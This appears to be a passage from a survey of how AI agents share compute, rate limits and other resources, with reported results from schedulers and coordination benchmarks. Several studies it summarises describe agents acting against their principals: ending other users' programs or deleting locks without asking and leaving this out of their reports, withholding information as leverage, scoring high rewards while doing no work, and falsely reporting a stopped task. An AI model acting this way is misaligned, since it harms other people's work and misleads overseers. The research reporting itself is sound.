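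Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent.xpu*, describe a scheduler that works between the computations. It is for a personal computer that runs its own model, which serves both the user and background agents. If the user asks a question while the model is working for a background agent, the scheduler lets the current computation finish and then switches. It divides the reading of a prompt into pieces that take less than 100 milliseconds each, so the user's question doesn't have to wait for the model to finish reading a long document. For the interrupted task, the scheduler keeps a record of:

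- the layer it had reached (a model passes each token through a fixed series of layers)
- where in memory its *KV cache* is, meaning the intermediate results for the tokens the model has already processed
- the output of the computations it has just completed
- the computations that remain.

This takes almost no time, because the results are already in memory that all the computer's processors share. The scheduler only has to note where they are, and the model doesn't repeat any work when the task resumes. To prevent starvation, the scheduler first resumes any background task that has waited longer than a set limit. Otherwise, it picks the task closest to finishing its prompt.

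Wei and colleagues tested this on an Intel chip with a small model. The user's requests took less than a quarter as long as with existing software, and the system completed 1.6 to 6.8 times as much background work. Pausing accounts for only part of the improvement, since the system also divides work between two kinds of processor and fills gaps in the user's tasks with background work. It assumes that the user makes only one request at a time.

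*AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early design for an agent operating system, interrupts the model between tokens. Suppose an agent must check whether it will rain at a flight's destination, and its time slice ends when the model has written "Search weather". AIOS saves those words, lets another agent use the model, and later has the model continue with "in Paris". If AIOS has access to the model's internal scores, it can also save the alternative continuations the model was scoring. If it saves only the text, the model has to process the prompt and the unfinished answer again, unless the server has kept the KV cache.

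The schedulers that followed in 2026 mostly work outside the model. They can hold back an agent's next call or its next turn, but they can't interrupt the computation on a provider's chips. How long they have to wait for a pause depends on what the agent is doing. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, measured this in about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, recorded by 43 developers. The table combines their timings with the Agent.xpu figure:

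| Pause point | Possible wait before the pause | What the system must save |
|---|---|---|
| Between computations | Under 0.1 seconds in Agent.xpu | Layer reached, intermediate results, remaining computations |
| Between tokens | About 0.02 seconds once the answer has begun | The text so far, and preferably the KV cache |
| Between model calls | Up to one model call (median about 5 seconds) and its tool calls (median 0.3 seconds) | The history of messages and tool results |
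| Between turns | Up to one turn (median 38 seconds, average 4.3 minutes) | The history, the files and any programs still running |

Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they made up 85% of the time agents spent on tools, so the median for tool calls is misleading here. A scheduler that tries to pause an agent at a random moment while a tool is running will usually have to wait for one of these long calls or cut it off.

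### What time slices did for AIOS

Mei and colleagues tested AIOS with up to 250 agents running at once. The agents solved programming problems with one model, which could process only one prompt at a time. All times are in minutes:

| Scheduler | Total time | Average wait | 90th-percentile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| First in, first out | 74.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Time slices | 77.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

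Most of the improvement came from having a queue at all. Without one, agents sent prompts that didn't fit into the graphics card's memory, received an error and tried again. Compared with the simple queue, time slices made the whole job take 4% longer but shortened the 90th-percentile wait by 16%. Microsoft faced the same trade-off when it chose time slices for Windows NT. The problems in this test were short, however, and switching adds much more overhead when agents have long histories.

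### The cost of switching between agents

Suppose an agent has a history of 100,000 tokens, and the scheduler lets it write 1,000 tokens before switching to another agent. If the server discards the agent's KV cache at each switch, the model has to reprocess the whole history before it can write the next 1,000 tokens, which is about 100 old tokens for every new one.

Reading a token costs less than writing one. If *H* is the length of the history, *q* the number of tokens written per slice, *r* the price of reading a token and *w* the price of writing one, the share of the cost that goes on rereading is

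*Hr* / (*Hr* + *qw*).

This has the same form as the formula for processor time lost to context switches. Zhu and colleagues list the June 2026 prices for several Claude Opus models as $5 per million tokens for reading, $0.50 for reading from a cache and $25 for writing. With a history of 100,000 tokens, those prices give:

| Tokens written per slice | Tokens reread per token written | Share spent on rereading, no cache | Share spent on rereading, with cache |
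|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 95% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 67% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 17% | 2% |

A slice would have to be about 2 million tokens long without a cache, or 200,000 with one, to bring the share down to 1%. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median model call generated only 214 tokens.

Such short calls are practical only because of caching. A model call ends whenever the agent needs a tool, and the next call has to include the whole history again, whether or not another agent used the model in between. Servers therefore keep the KV cache for a while after each call, and 95.7% of the tokens the agents sent came from a cache. A scheduler can switch agents between model calls with little extra computation if an agent's cache is still there when it resumes.

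The length of the pause therefore matters. Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses began after gaps of more than 5 minutes, and that almost every call missed after an hour. The median call read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 and generated 214. At Claude Opus prices, including the charge for writing to the cache, that call costs about 7 cents, or about 75 cents if the cache has expired. By contrast, a paused program's registers are no harder to restore after an hour than after a millisecond.

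A provider could keep the caches for longer, but they take up storage. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much, assuming that a call finds its whole history in the cache if the gap was shorter than the time limit and none of it otherwise:

| Time limit | Calls that find the cache | Storage for paused sessions, relative to active ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | about 1.9 |
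| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 |

Keeping histories for an hour instead of 5 minutes takes 2.7 times the storage and spares fewer than 5 additional calls in 100 from reprocessing their history. But those histories are long, so reprocessing them would take a lot of computation.

### AgentRM: three queues and a 30-second limit

AgentRM, the scheduler that Jianshu She designed in response to the user reports, sits between the agents and the model providers. It has separate queues for user messages, sub-agent work and background tasks. When a slot becomes free, AgentRM fills it from the highest-priority queue that isn't empty. Long-running tasks move to a lower queue, and AgentRM periodically raises the priority of tasks so that none starves.

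The queues only determine which turn starts next. In the published algorithm, a turn keeps its slot once it has one, so a user's message would still have to wait if background work had filled every slot. AgentRM therefore checks every 5 seconds for hung turns that have held a slot for more than 30 seconds. It retries them and ends those that fail again.

The paper tests this in a simulation against simpler schedulers. In the hardest test for reliability, five agents attempted 63 turns, and each turn had a 30% chance of hanging:

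| | First in, first out | Priority queue | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th-percentile delay | 563 seconds | 563 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Stuck turns | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Slot time lost to stuck turns | 2,441 seconds | 2,441 seconds | 97 seconds |
| Turns completed per minute | 4.1 | 4.1 | 11.0 |

The plain priority queue did no better than first in, first out. This suggests that most of the benefit came from retrying and ending stuck turns, not from the order in which turns started. A test with 30 turns in three seconds and few failures also suggests this, since AgentRM's 95th-percentile delay was 47 seconds, between the 45 and 52 seconds of the simpler schedulers. None of the simpler schedulers had a time limit, so the tests can't show whether a single queue with a 30-second limit would have done as well as AgentRM.

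The results also depend on the simulation's assumption that a retry of a hung turn succeeds half the time. AgentRM recovered 15 of 20 hung turns in the test above, which is what two attempts at those odds would give on average. If turns hang because the provider has an outage, retries could fail much more often.

A real scheduler would also have difficulty telling which turns have hung. More than half of the turns that Zhu and colleagues recorded took longer than 30 seconds, and nearly all of these were presumably doing useful work. Similarly, Local Reboot in Windows 3.1 could not distinguish a stuck spreadsheet from one that was still calculating.

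The abstract of the AgentRM paper makes the results look better than they were. It reports no stuck agents, compared with 29 for the simpler schedulers, but the 29 comes from a 280-turn test in which AgentRM still had 7. The paper also attributes an 86% reduction in delay and a 168% increase in throughput to this test, but those figures match the test with the 30% failure rate. In the 280-turn test, AgentRM cut the 95th-percentile delay from 640 to 323 seconds and raised throughput by 68%. Even with AgentRM, 269 of the 280 turns were delayed by more than 30 seconds.

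Ending a turn frees its slot, but Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, point out that the agent may still have tool calls in progress and hold credentials that remain valid after it has gone. They propose that the system cancel the calls, revoke the credentials and, where a call can't be cancelled, record what someone has to do to repair its effects. They would also schedule model time separately from tool time, because an agent can run up large model costs while it appears idle to the operating system. The paper doesn't measure how well these proposals would work.

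### Rate limits as a shared resource

A scheduler can't take back used rate-limit quota the way it can take back a processor. The provider counts each request once an agent sends it, so the scheduler can only delay or refuse the next one.

If an account is limited to 50 requests a minute, a faulty loop that sends one request a second uses up the allowance in 50 seconds. Agents can also exceed the limit when none of them is faulty, for instance if ten agents each send six requests in the same minute.

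Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *HIVEMIND*. They started 11 Claude Code agents at once on a single account, and three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe all 11 would have succeeded if they had been started five seconds apart, but they didn't test this.

Their remedy, HiveMind, is a program that receives all the agents' requests and passes them on to the provider. The agents themselves don't need to change. It works roughly like this:

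1. *Admission control* limits how many requests can be in progress at once. Any others wait.
2. HiveMind counts the requests and tokens of the past minute, reads what the provider reports about the remaining allowance, and holds requests back when little is left.
3. If a request fails or responses become slow, it halves the number of requests allowed at once. While responses are fast enough, it raises the number by 0.5 at a time. If an error cuts the limit from 10 to 5, it therefore takes ten good intervals to get back to 10.
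4. If at least half of the last 20 requests failed, it refuses all requests for 10 seconds and then tries a single one.
5. It retries a failed request after a delay that doubles with each attempt, plus a small random amount. The agent only notices that the response took longer.

The rule in step 3 comes from the internet, where computers use it to avoid overloading the network. HiveMind can also give each agent a token budget. When the budget runs out, HiveMind saves the agent's state and stops the agent.

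Agents could retry failed requests without HiveMind, but their retries might interfere with each other. If the provider rejects ten agents' requests at the same moment and each agent retries two seconds later, all ten requests arrive together and exceed the limit again. HiveMind sends retries through the same admission control as other requests, so they don't all go out at once.

Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind with simulated agents and a simulated provider. With five agents, none failed with or without HiveMind. With 10, 20 and 50 agents, all of them failed without HiveMind, while 10%, 10% and 0% failed with it, respectively. In a test modelled on the original incident, with 11 agents and random connection errors, HiveMind reduced the failure rate from 73% to 18%. The work took longer with HiveMind because requests had to wait, whereas most agents without it failed and stopped early.

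They then repeated the 11-agent test with parts of HiveMind switched off:

| Configuration | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
| Everything on | 0 of 11 |
| No admission control | 0 of 11 |
| No adjustment for errors and slow responses | 1 of 11 |
| No retries | 7 of 11 |
| Admission control only | 9 of 11 |

Admission control was not enough on its own, although Agyemang and colleagues had expected it to be. It limits how many requests run at once, but not how many the agents send per minute. If at most five requests can run at once and each takes two seconds, the agents can still send 150 a minute. Admission control also doesn't help when a request fails because of a bad connection.

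The small differences in the table don't mean much, because the complete system lost none of its 11 agents here but two of 11 when it ran the same scenario in the main test. The simulated agents also gave up at the first error, so retries probably helped them more than they would help an agent that already retries. Tests with two real models on local servers confirmed that HiveMind adds less than 3 milliseconds per request. They couldn't show whether it prevents failures, because those servers queue requests themselves and no agent failed with or without HiveMind.

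HiveMind manages only the connection to the model, so it doesn't stop agents from overwriting each other's files.

### The Agent Board: waiting without holding anything

Agents often have to wait for something that takes hours, such as a computation or a person's approval. If the harness keeps the tool call open throughout, the agent occupies a slot, and the call may time out. If the agent instead checks repeatedly whether the wait is over, each check requires a model call.

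Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, describe how their company, Corvic, handles agents that have to wait. The board is a shared table of tasks that agents and people can read and change. An agent that has to wait writes down what it is waiting for and what it will do next, asks the board to notify it and ends its turn. While it waits, it uses no process and makes no model calls. When a job finishes, another agent, the Board Keeper, is told, finds the tasks on the board that were waiting for that job and adds the news to them. This starts a new turn for the waiting agent.

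Hunt and colleagues compare the board to an operating system's scheduler. An agent's turn is like a program's time on the processor, and ending the turn is like sleeping until an event. If a notification arrives during a turn, the harness lets the tool calls in progress finish and then starts a new turn, so it interrupts agents only between tool calls. The comparison fails for saved state, because an agent's saved state is text that the model has to read and interpret again.

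They estimated the cost of waiting in a simulation with one small model. The figures are average tokens per task:

| Method | 10-minute job | 24-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Check every 15 minutes, keeping the full history | 273 | 152,025 |
| Check every 15 minutes, seeing only the current status | 198 | 11,881 |
| Agent Board | 915 | 923 |
| Ordinary script that starts the agent when the job ends | 203 | 212 |

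In the first row, every check adds to the history, which the next check has to reread in full, so a 24-hour job costs more than 500 times as much as a 10-minute one, though it is only 144 times as long. The board's cost doesn't depend on the length of the job. The ordinary script costs even less, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, because it needs neither a note nor a Board Keeper. Unlike a script, the board lets agents describe in plain language what they are waiting for, and lets other agents and people read the record.

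The note is meant to spare the agent from rereading its history. Hunt and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that moved up to 200 database tables, started a long job and ended its turn. When it resumed, it had to give the job's number, how many tables it had moved, which table came next and a setting it had discovered along the way. With 200 tables, the results were:

| What the agent had when it resumed | Correct runs |
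|---|---|
| Its full history | 20 of 20 |
| A note it wrote without further guidance | 1 of 20 |
| A note it wrote with a list of the four facts to include | 20 of 20 |

In 17 of the 19 failures with an unguided note, the agent had left out how many tables it had moved. A processor has a fixed set of registers to save, but an agent has no list of the facts it will need later unless someone writes one.

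The guided note shortened the prompt on resumption from 8,308 tokens to 639. Writing the note also used tokens, so a single pause used 10,978 in total, compared with 9,401 for rereading the history. The note would presumably save tokens overall if the agent reused it over several pauses.

The Board Keeper missed 9 of 250 simulated cases in which a finished job should have woken an agent, although it never woke the wrong one. A missed notification is worse than an unnecessary one because the agent may wait forever. The Board Keeper also checks the board again whenever an agent asks for a notification, in case the job finished just before the request.

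The board doesn't detect deadlocks between agents. An operating system that knows which program is waiting for which resource can check for circular waits, but on the board this information has to be extracted from ordinary sentences. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a person or the Board Keeper might notice a deadlock, but they don't yet have a reliable way to detect one.

The board also doesn't reliably show when an agent has failed. If an agent fails partway through a task it manages itself, the task can stay "in progress" indefinitely. When a task was delegated to a separate agent, Corvic's system marked it "done" when that agent stopped, whatever the reason. In 16 real delegations, three agents failed, and the board listed all three tasks as done.

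### Suspending idle sessions on shared machines

An agent waiting for its user may also keep a machine occupied. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses a day of records from three agent applications in commercial use, covering about 179,000 sessions. The sessions spent far more time idle, with their state still stored, than working.

Williams and Nardini (2026), in *Agents are sessions, not requests*, apply this to a company that runs coding agents on a shared cluster, a group of machines managed together. They assume that a developer sends two prompts an hour and that each prompt takes the agent 396 seconds, the average in a study of GitHub Copilot. At that rate, the agent works for 22% of the day. If every session has its own reserved share of a machine, the company also pays for the 78% of the day when the agent is idle.

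Agent Substrate, a system that Google made generally available in November 2026, can suspend such a session by copying the agent's running programs and files to storage and freeing its place on the machine. When the next request arrives, it restores the agent on any machine with room. AX, a companion system that runs on top of Agent Substrate, currently restores only the files. The programs start afresh, so a test server that the agent had left running, for example, would no longer be running.

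If the company suspends each session after two idle minutes, the session occupies a machine for 29% of the day instead of all of it. Google says computing costs could fall by up to 40%.

Agent Substrate can take a machine away from an idle agent, but it doesn't do so on its own. The harness, or another program in front of it, has to decide when the agent has been idle for long enough and request its suspension. Until then, the agent keeps its place. If idle agents occupy every place, a request for another agent waits for up to 5 seconds by default and then fails. A harness that never requests suspensions can therefore lock out other users, much as OpenClaw's finished sub-agents did.

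Restoring the machine also doesn't restore the model provider's KV cache. If a developer comes back from a two-hour meeting, Agent Substrate can restore the agent's files and programs, but the provider has almost certainly discarded the cache, so the first model call has to process the whole history again at full price.

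## 2026: Tests of whether AI agents share without being forced

AgentRM, HiveMind and Agent Substrate all manage agents from outside. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested what agents do when nothing outside them divides up a shared resource. Copies of the same model often blocked one another or used up a common stock, and agents that could end a competing program often did so. One paragraph of instructions prevented the failure in the simplest test, but an instruction to be careful made only a small difference in the most realistic one.

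### Five philosophers and five forks

In the dining philosophers puzzle, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and puts them down afterwards.

Suppose five philosophers all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment. Each now needs the fork that the neighbour on the right is holding. If they all keep waiting, nobody will ever eat.

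This state meets all four of Coffman's conditions for deadlock: only one philosopher can hold a fork at a time, each keeps one fork while waiting for another, they wait for one another in a circle, and nobody can take a fork by force. If a waiter could take one philosopher's fork and give it to the neighbour waiting for it, that neighbour would eat and put down two forks, and the others could then eat in turn. The puzzle has no waiter, so the philosophers have to avoid the deadlock by cooperating.

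One solution is an odd-even rule for philosophers numbered 0 to 4, counting to the right around the table. Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, and odd-numbered ones take the left fork first. If two reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it.

1. Philosophers 0 and 1 reach for the fork between them, and 0 gets it. Philosophers 2 and 3 reach for the fork between them, and 2 gets it. Philosopher 4 takes the fork between 4 and 0.
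2. Philosophers 2 and 4 each find their left fork free, take it and eat. Philosopher 0 has to wait for philosopher 4's fork.

A deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork. That can't happen here, because philosophers 0 and 1 both try to pick up the same fork first, so while one holds it, the other has none.

### How often language models deadlocked

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this puzzle to language models. Each philosopher was a separate copy of the same model. At each step it could take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. It could see whether the two adjacent forks were free, but not the rest of the table. The prompt explained deadlock and set a goal of as many meals as possible, fairly distributed. An episode lasted up to 30 steps.

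In simultaneous mode, all the philosophers chose at once. In turn-by-turn mode, they chose one after another, and each could see the result of the earlier choices. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in deadlock with five philosophers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Episodes | Simultaneous | Simultaneous, with one message per step | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
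| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 65% | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 60% | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 93% | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 87% | 0% (0–11) |
| Random choice | 30 | 13% (5–30) | – | 0% (0–11) |

In simultaneous mode, every model deadlocked more often than a program that chose at random, although the intervals for GPT-5.2 and random choice overlap. A table can deadlock in only two ways, with everyone holding the left fork or everyone holding the right. If five philosophers each pick one of the four actions at random, the chance of deadlock at the first step is 1 in 512. Copies of one model are in the same situation, tend to reason alike and often make the same choice.

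In one game with three philosophers, each copy of GPT-5.2 decided to follow a "consistent order" and took its right fork, which caused the deadlock. A consistent order can prevent deadlock, but only if it applies to the forks themselves, just as programs can avoid deadlock by all requesting the scanner before the CD recorder. "Right fork first" doesn't set such an order, because each philosopher's right fork is a different fork.

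GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok averaged about 0.45 meals per step, compared with 0.30 for random choice. But this measure inflates the scores of tables that deadlock, because it divides meals by the length of the episode, and a deadlock ends the episode early.

Turn-taking should make the puzzle easy, and only two of the five models, Claude and Grok, deadlocked in that mode. In its deadlocked episodes, Claude chose to wait about 36% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini. The action logs show the philosophers alternating between waiting and reaching for forks without success. Nobody got two forks or released one before the episode ran out of time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count this as deadlock because nobody made progress. They expect that a prompt discouraging waiting would help, but they didn't test one. A time limit like AgentRM's would end such a standoff whether the agents were stuck or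 choosing to wait.

### Which changes prevented deadlock

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help the model that had deadlocked most, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in simultaneous mode. A fairness score of 1 means that all five philosophers ate equally often:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Prompt without the goals | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
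| One message per step | 87% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 5% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' choices | 5% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Odd-even rule | 0% | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Most of these rows are based on 20 episodes, so where the result is 0%, the true rate could be as high as 16%. The difference between 0% and 90% is still far too large to be due to chance.

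A single message didn't help because the philosophers sent it with their action, so their neighbours read it one step too late. The philosophers also often didn't do what they had announced. GPT-5.2's actions matched its messages only 29% of the time. With three rounds of messages, the philosophers could discuss their plans before anyone took a fork, and some could agree to go later. This required four to five times as many model calls, whereas the odd-even rule added only a paragraph to the prompt.

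The odd-even rule produced the most meals but was the least fair. Philosopher 1 needs the same first fork as philosopher 0 and loses every tie for it. Philosopher 3 loses to philosopher 2 in the same way. If everyone follows the rule for 30 steps, and each meal keeps its forks in use for one more step, the philosophers eat 22 meals, divided 10, 6, 6, 0 and 0. These figures match the reported throughput and fairness exactly. The rule prevented deadlock but starved two of the five philosophers. Giving a contested fork to whoever has waited longest should solve this, just as printing files in order of arrival keeps any file from waiting forever.

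Larger groups also deadlocked less often. With ten philosophers, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 77% to 17%, because a deadlock requires all ten to hold exactly one fork each. With three, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of episodes. Developers who run two or three copies of the same model together may therefore see more deadlocks than those who run many.

### A high score without a single meal

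Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested newer models in June 2026. This time, the philosophers took turns in a random order for five rounds, and eating was a separate action. The deadlock rates are therefore not comparable with those in DPBench. Each row covers 30 episodes with five philosophers, and throughput is the number of meals divided by the number of turns:

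| Model | Reward | Deadlock | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 0.105 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 0.076 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.128 | 87% | 0.020 |

Mistral's model came third without ever eating. The reward for an episode was

1.0 × *no deadlock* + 0.5 × *throughput* − 0.3 × *variance of meals* − 0.1 × *share of actions spent waiting*

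where *no deadlock* is 1 if the episode ended without one and 0 otherwise, and the variance measures how unequally the philosophers ate. Mistral's philosophers avoided deadlock in 25 of 30 episodes, or 83.3%. They ate nothing, so throughput was zero, and so was the variance, because they all ate equally little. They spent 6.2% of their actions waiting. The average reward is therefore 0.833 − 0.1 × 0.062 = 0.827.

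Eating lowered the scores of the better models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.900 + 0.053 − 0.063 − 0.023, or about 0.866. Its meals added 0.053 to the score but also took away 0.063, because some philosophers ate while others didn't. Eating also lowered the scores of the other three closed models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The short episodes made this worse. A meal takes at least three turns (two to pick up the forks and one to eat), so no philosopher could eat more than once in five rounds. If only one philosopher ate, the reward rose by 0.02 for the meal and fell by at least 0.048 for the inequality. Episodes with one, two or three meals scored lower than episodes with none, and only those with four or more scored higher.

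A small version of DeepSeek-R1 even averaged a reward of 1.0 in all nine settings of a side experiment. Its philosophers never picked up a fork, because the harness couldn't parse any of the model's output as an action.

An agent can always avoid deadlock by never asking for anything. A monitor that checks only for deadlock would therefore miss a group of agents that do no work. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also used this reward to train Qwen3-14B. After training, its throughput fell from 0.020 to 0.008 and its deadlock rate rose slightly. They did only one short training run, so the flaw in the reward may not be the cause.

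### Drawing on a common stock

Unlike a fork, which can be reused after each meal, a common stock can run out. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model manage electricity for four users who shared a reserve. Each user had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) during the day but needed 10 at night, so together they were 11 kWh short in every round. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it renewed itself fastest. Once empty, it didn't renew itself.

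The researchers varied only how fast the reserve renewed and ran each setting ten times with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. When the reserve could renew 11 kWh or more per round, the agents kept it at a healthy level. When it could renew at most 9.17 kWh, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average after 14 to 20 of the 24 rounds. In those runs, they had to buy more than 90% of their grid electricity after the reserve first ran out.

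The shortfall that caused this was small, at 1.83 kWh per round. Covering it would have taken less than half a kilowatt-hour from each user, under 5% of a night's demand. The agents could switch off some of their demand, and a calculated policy that made sensible cuts kept the reserve going.

The prompt told each agent to secure its own supply for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds. The agents behaved more like impatient users. They couldn't talk or see what the others had taken, so the experiment can't show whether they planned poorly or failed to coordinate. More reasoning greatly reduced the problem for Gemini but not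 for the other two models.

Rate limits are more forgiving, since a per-minute allowance returns in full however badly the agents overused it.

People seem to do better than language models at such tasks. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people and groups of language models collected apples that grew back over time. The human groups typically finished with apples left, even when they couldn't communicate, while the models tended to use up the supply.

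Competition between users could make restraint harder to maintain. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for such games, some selfish and some for the common good. In their common-stock game, an agent that takes intensively gets twice as much in that round as one that holds back. The researchers then simulated users who copied whichever assistants earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings ended up low. Even if a developer trains a model to hold back, users may switch to one that doesn't.

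### When an agent can take what it needs

Unlike the philosophers, who couldn't take a fork from a neighbour, an agent on a real computer often has permission to end other programs. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents use that permission. In each of 268 cases, another task was already running and held something the agent needed, such as a file lock, memory on a graphics card or a meeting room. The agent could act without asking for approval. If the two tasks couldn't coexist, the right response was to explain the conflict and let the user decide.

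Across 17 models and three harnesses, the agent completed its own task while the other task failed in 44.5% of runs. The rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code. In one case, GPT-5.5 needed a graphics card that another program was using to run a model for users. It ended that program, started its own training job and reported only that training was running. In another case, an agent deleted a lock that a running process was using to protect a folder of code.

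Ending a program this way isn't strictly preemption. One agent came closer by pausing the competing task and restarting it later, but that task still lost processor time it was using.

How often the other task failed depended heavily on the type of resource. It failed in 14% of runs when the two tasks only slowed each other down, for instance by competing for processor time, and in 55% when they competed for locks or reservations. The gap arises because an agent can still finish its work with a share of the processor's time, but a lock can't be divided.

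The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 65% of runs, and deliberately interfered in 69% of those. Adding a sentence that asked them to avoid affecting existing work lowered the overall failure rate only to 38.2%. In about a third of the runs where an agent deliberately displaced the other task, its final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

Xie and colleagues built every case around a conflict, so these figures don't show how often such damage happens in ordinary use. The other tasks were ordinary programs or bookings, with no way to object. An agent might treat another agent differently if the two could talk.

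### Unwilling to share, or lacking a rule

Models may fail in this way because they are not disposed to share, or because they are willing to share but lack a *protocol*, an agreed procedure for who goes first. Hasan and BusiReddyGari favour the second explanation, since a one-paragraph rule was enough to stop the deadlocks.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found evidence for the first. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. Sharing cost nothing, since the sender kept a copy, and the prompt told the agents to maximise the group's total revenue. The researchers also ran versions in which software answered every request for the agents, or made every request for them. The table shows the number of completed tasks as a share of what perfect cooperation achieved:

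| Model | Agents do everything | Software answers requests | Software makes requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 95% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when software answered the agents' requests, so it understood the task. When the agents answered the requests themselves, they withheld information from one another. In 39% of their private notes, they planned to withhold something or use it as leverage, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans.

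The measure isn't perfect. The o3-mini agents answered 95% of requests when they made the requests themselves, but did much worse when software made the requests. They may have had trouble handling so many automatic requests.

Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. Hiding information such as the other agents' earnings helped some models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%. An explicit rule that agents should request what they need, send what others ask for and submit finished tasks at once raised o3 from 17% to 31%, while a small bonus for each piece of information shared raised it to 49%. The rule worked better than the bonus for GPT-5-mini, which had also seemed unwilling to share, and doubled its output. A model that withholds information by default may still share it when told exactly what to do.

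A missing protocol explains the philosophers' deadlocks well, because following the rule was also the best way for most agents to eat. It explains less of what Xie and colleagues found, because an agent that left the other task alone could fail its own. Many agents saw the conflict and went ahead even after being told to be careful. However, that instruction didn't tell them to stop and ask the user if they couldn't avoid a conflict, and a more exact rule might have worked better.

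Most of these results come from models that are no longer the strongest. The puzzle experiments used models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the energy experiment used small, cheap ones. Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which displaced the other task in 46% of runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

Newer models may be better at recognising a deadlock. In *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems whose state changes, GPT-5.6 Sol answered up to 94.5% of the easy deadlock problems correctly and up to 69% of the hard ones, while many smaller models scored about 50% on both. That may not make them better at sharing. o3 also understood its task, and Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and how well its copies worked together, though they compared only eight models, too few to rule out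 a moderate link in either direction.

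## 2026: Stopping a running AI agent by force

If an agent doesn't yield, a person or the harness has to stop it. Tests of three coding agents in 2026 showed that this can fail. One agent reported that it had stopped a background task that was still running. Even a successful stop can leave a job half done, for instance with a customer's card charged but no receipt sent.

### Rules in the prompt and rules outside it

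Developers can restrict an agent by writing a rule in its prompt, such as "work only in this folder". They can also build the rule into the harness or the operating system, so that a forbidden action fails whatever the model produces. A rule in the prompt has the same weakness as cooperative scheduling, since it works only if the agent follows it.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, examined which kind of rule coding agents depend on. (Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged mode, which operating systems reserve for their own core.) They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, including time slices, locks and disk quotas, and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation, source code and research papers. Because they started from the textbooks, they could also record protections that agents lack completely. Each mechanism received one of these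 verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves differently | 14 |

Nine of the mechanisms are also labeled "novel" because agents add a problem that operating systems don't have. Tokens, for example, are both a computing resource and a financial cost.

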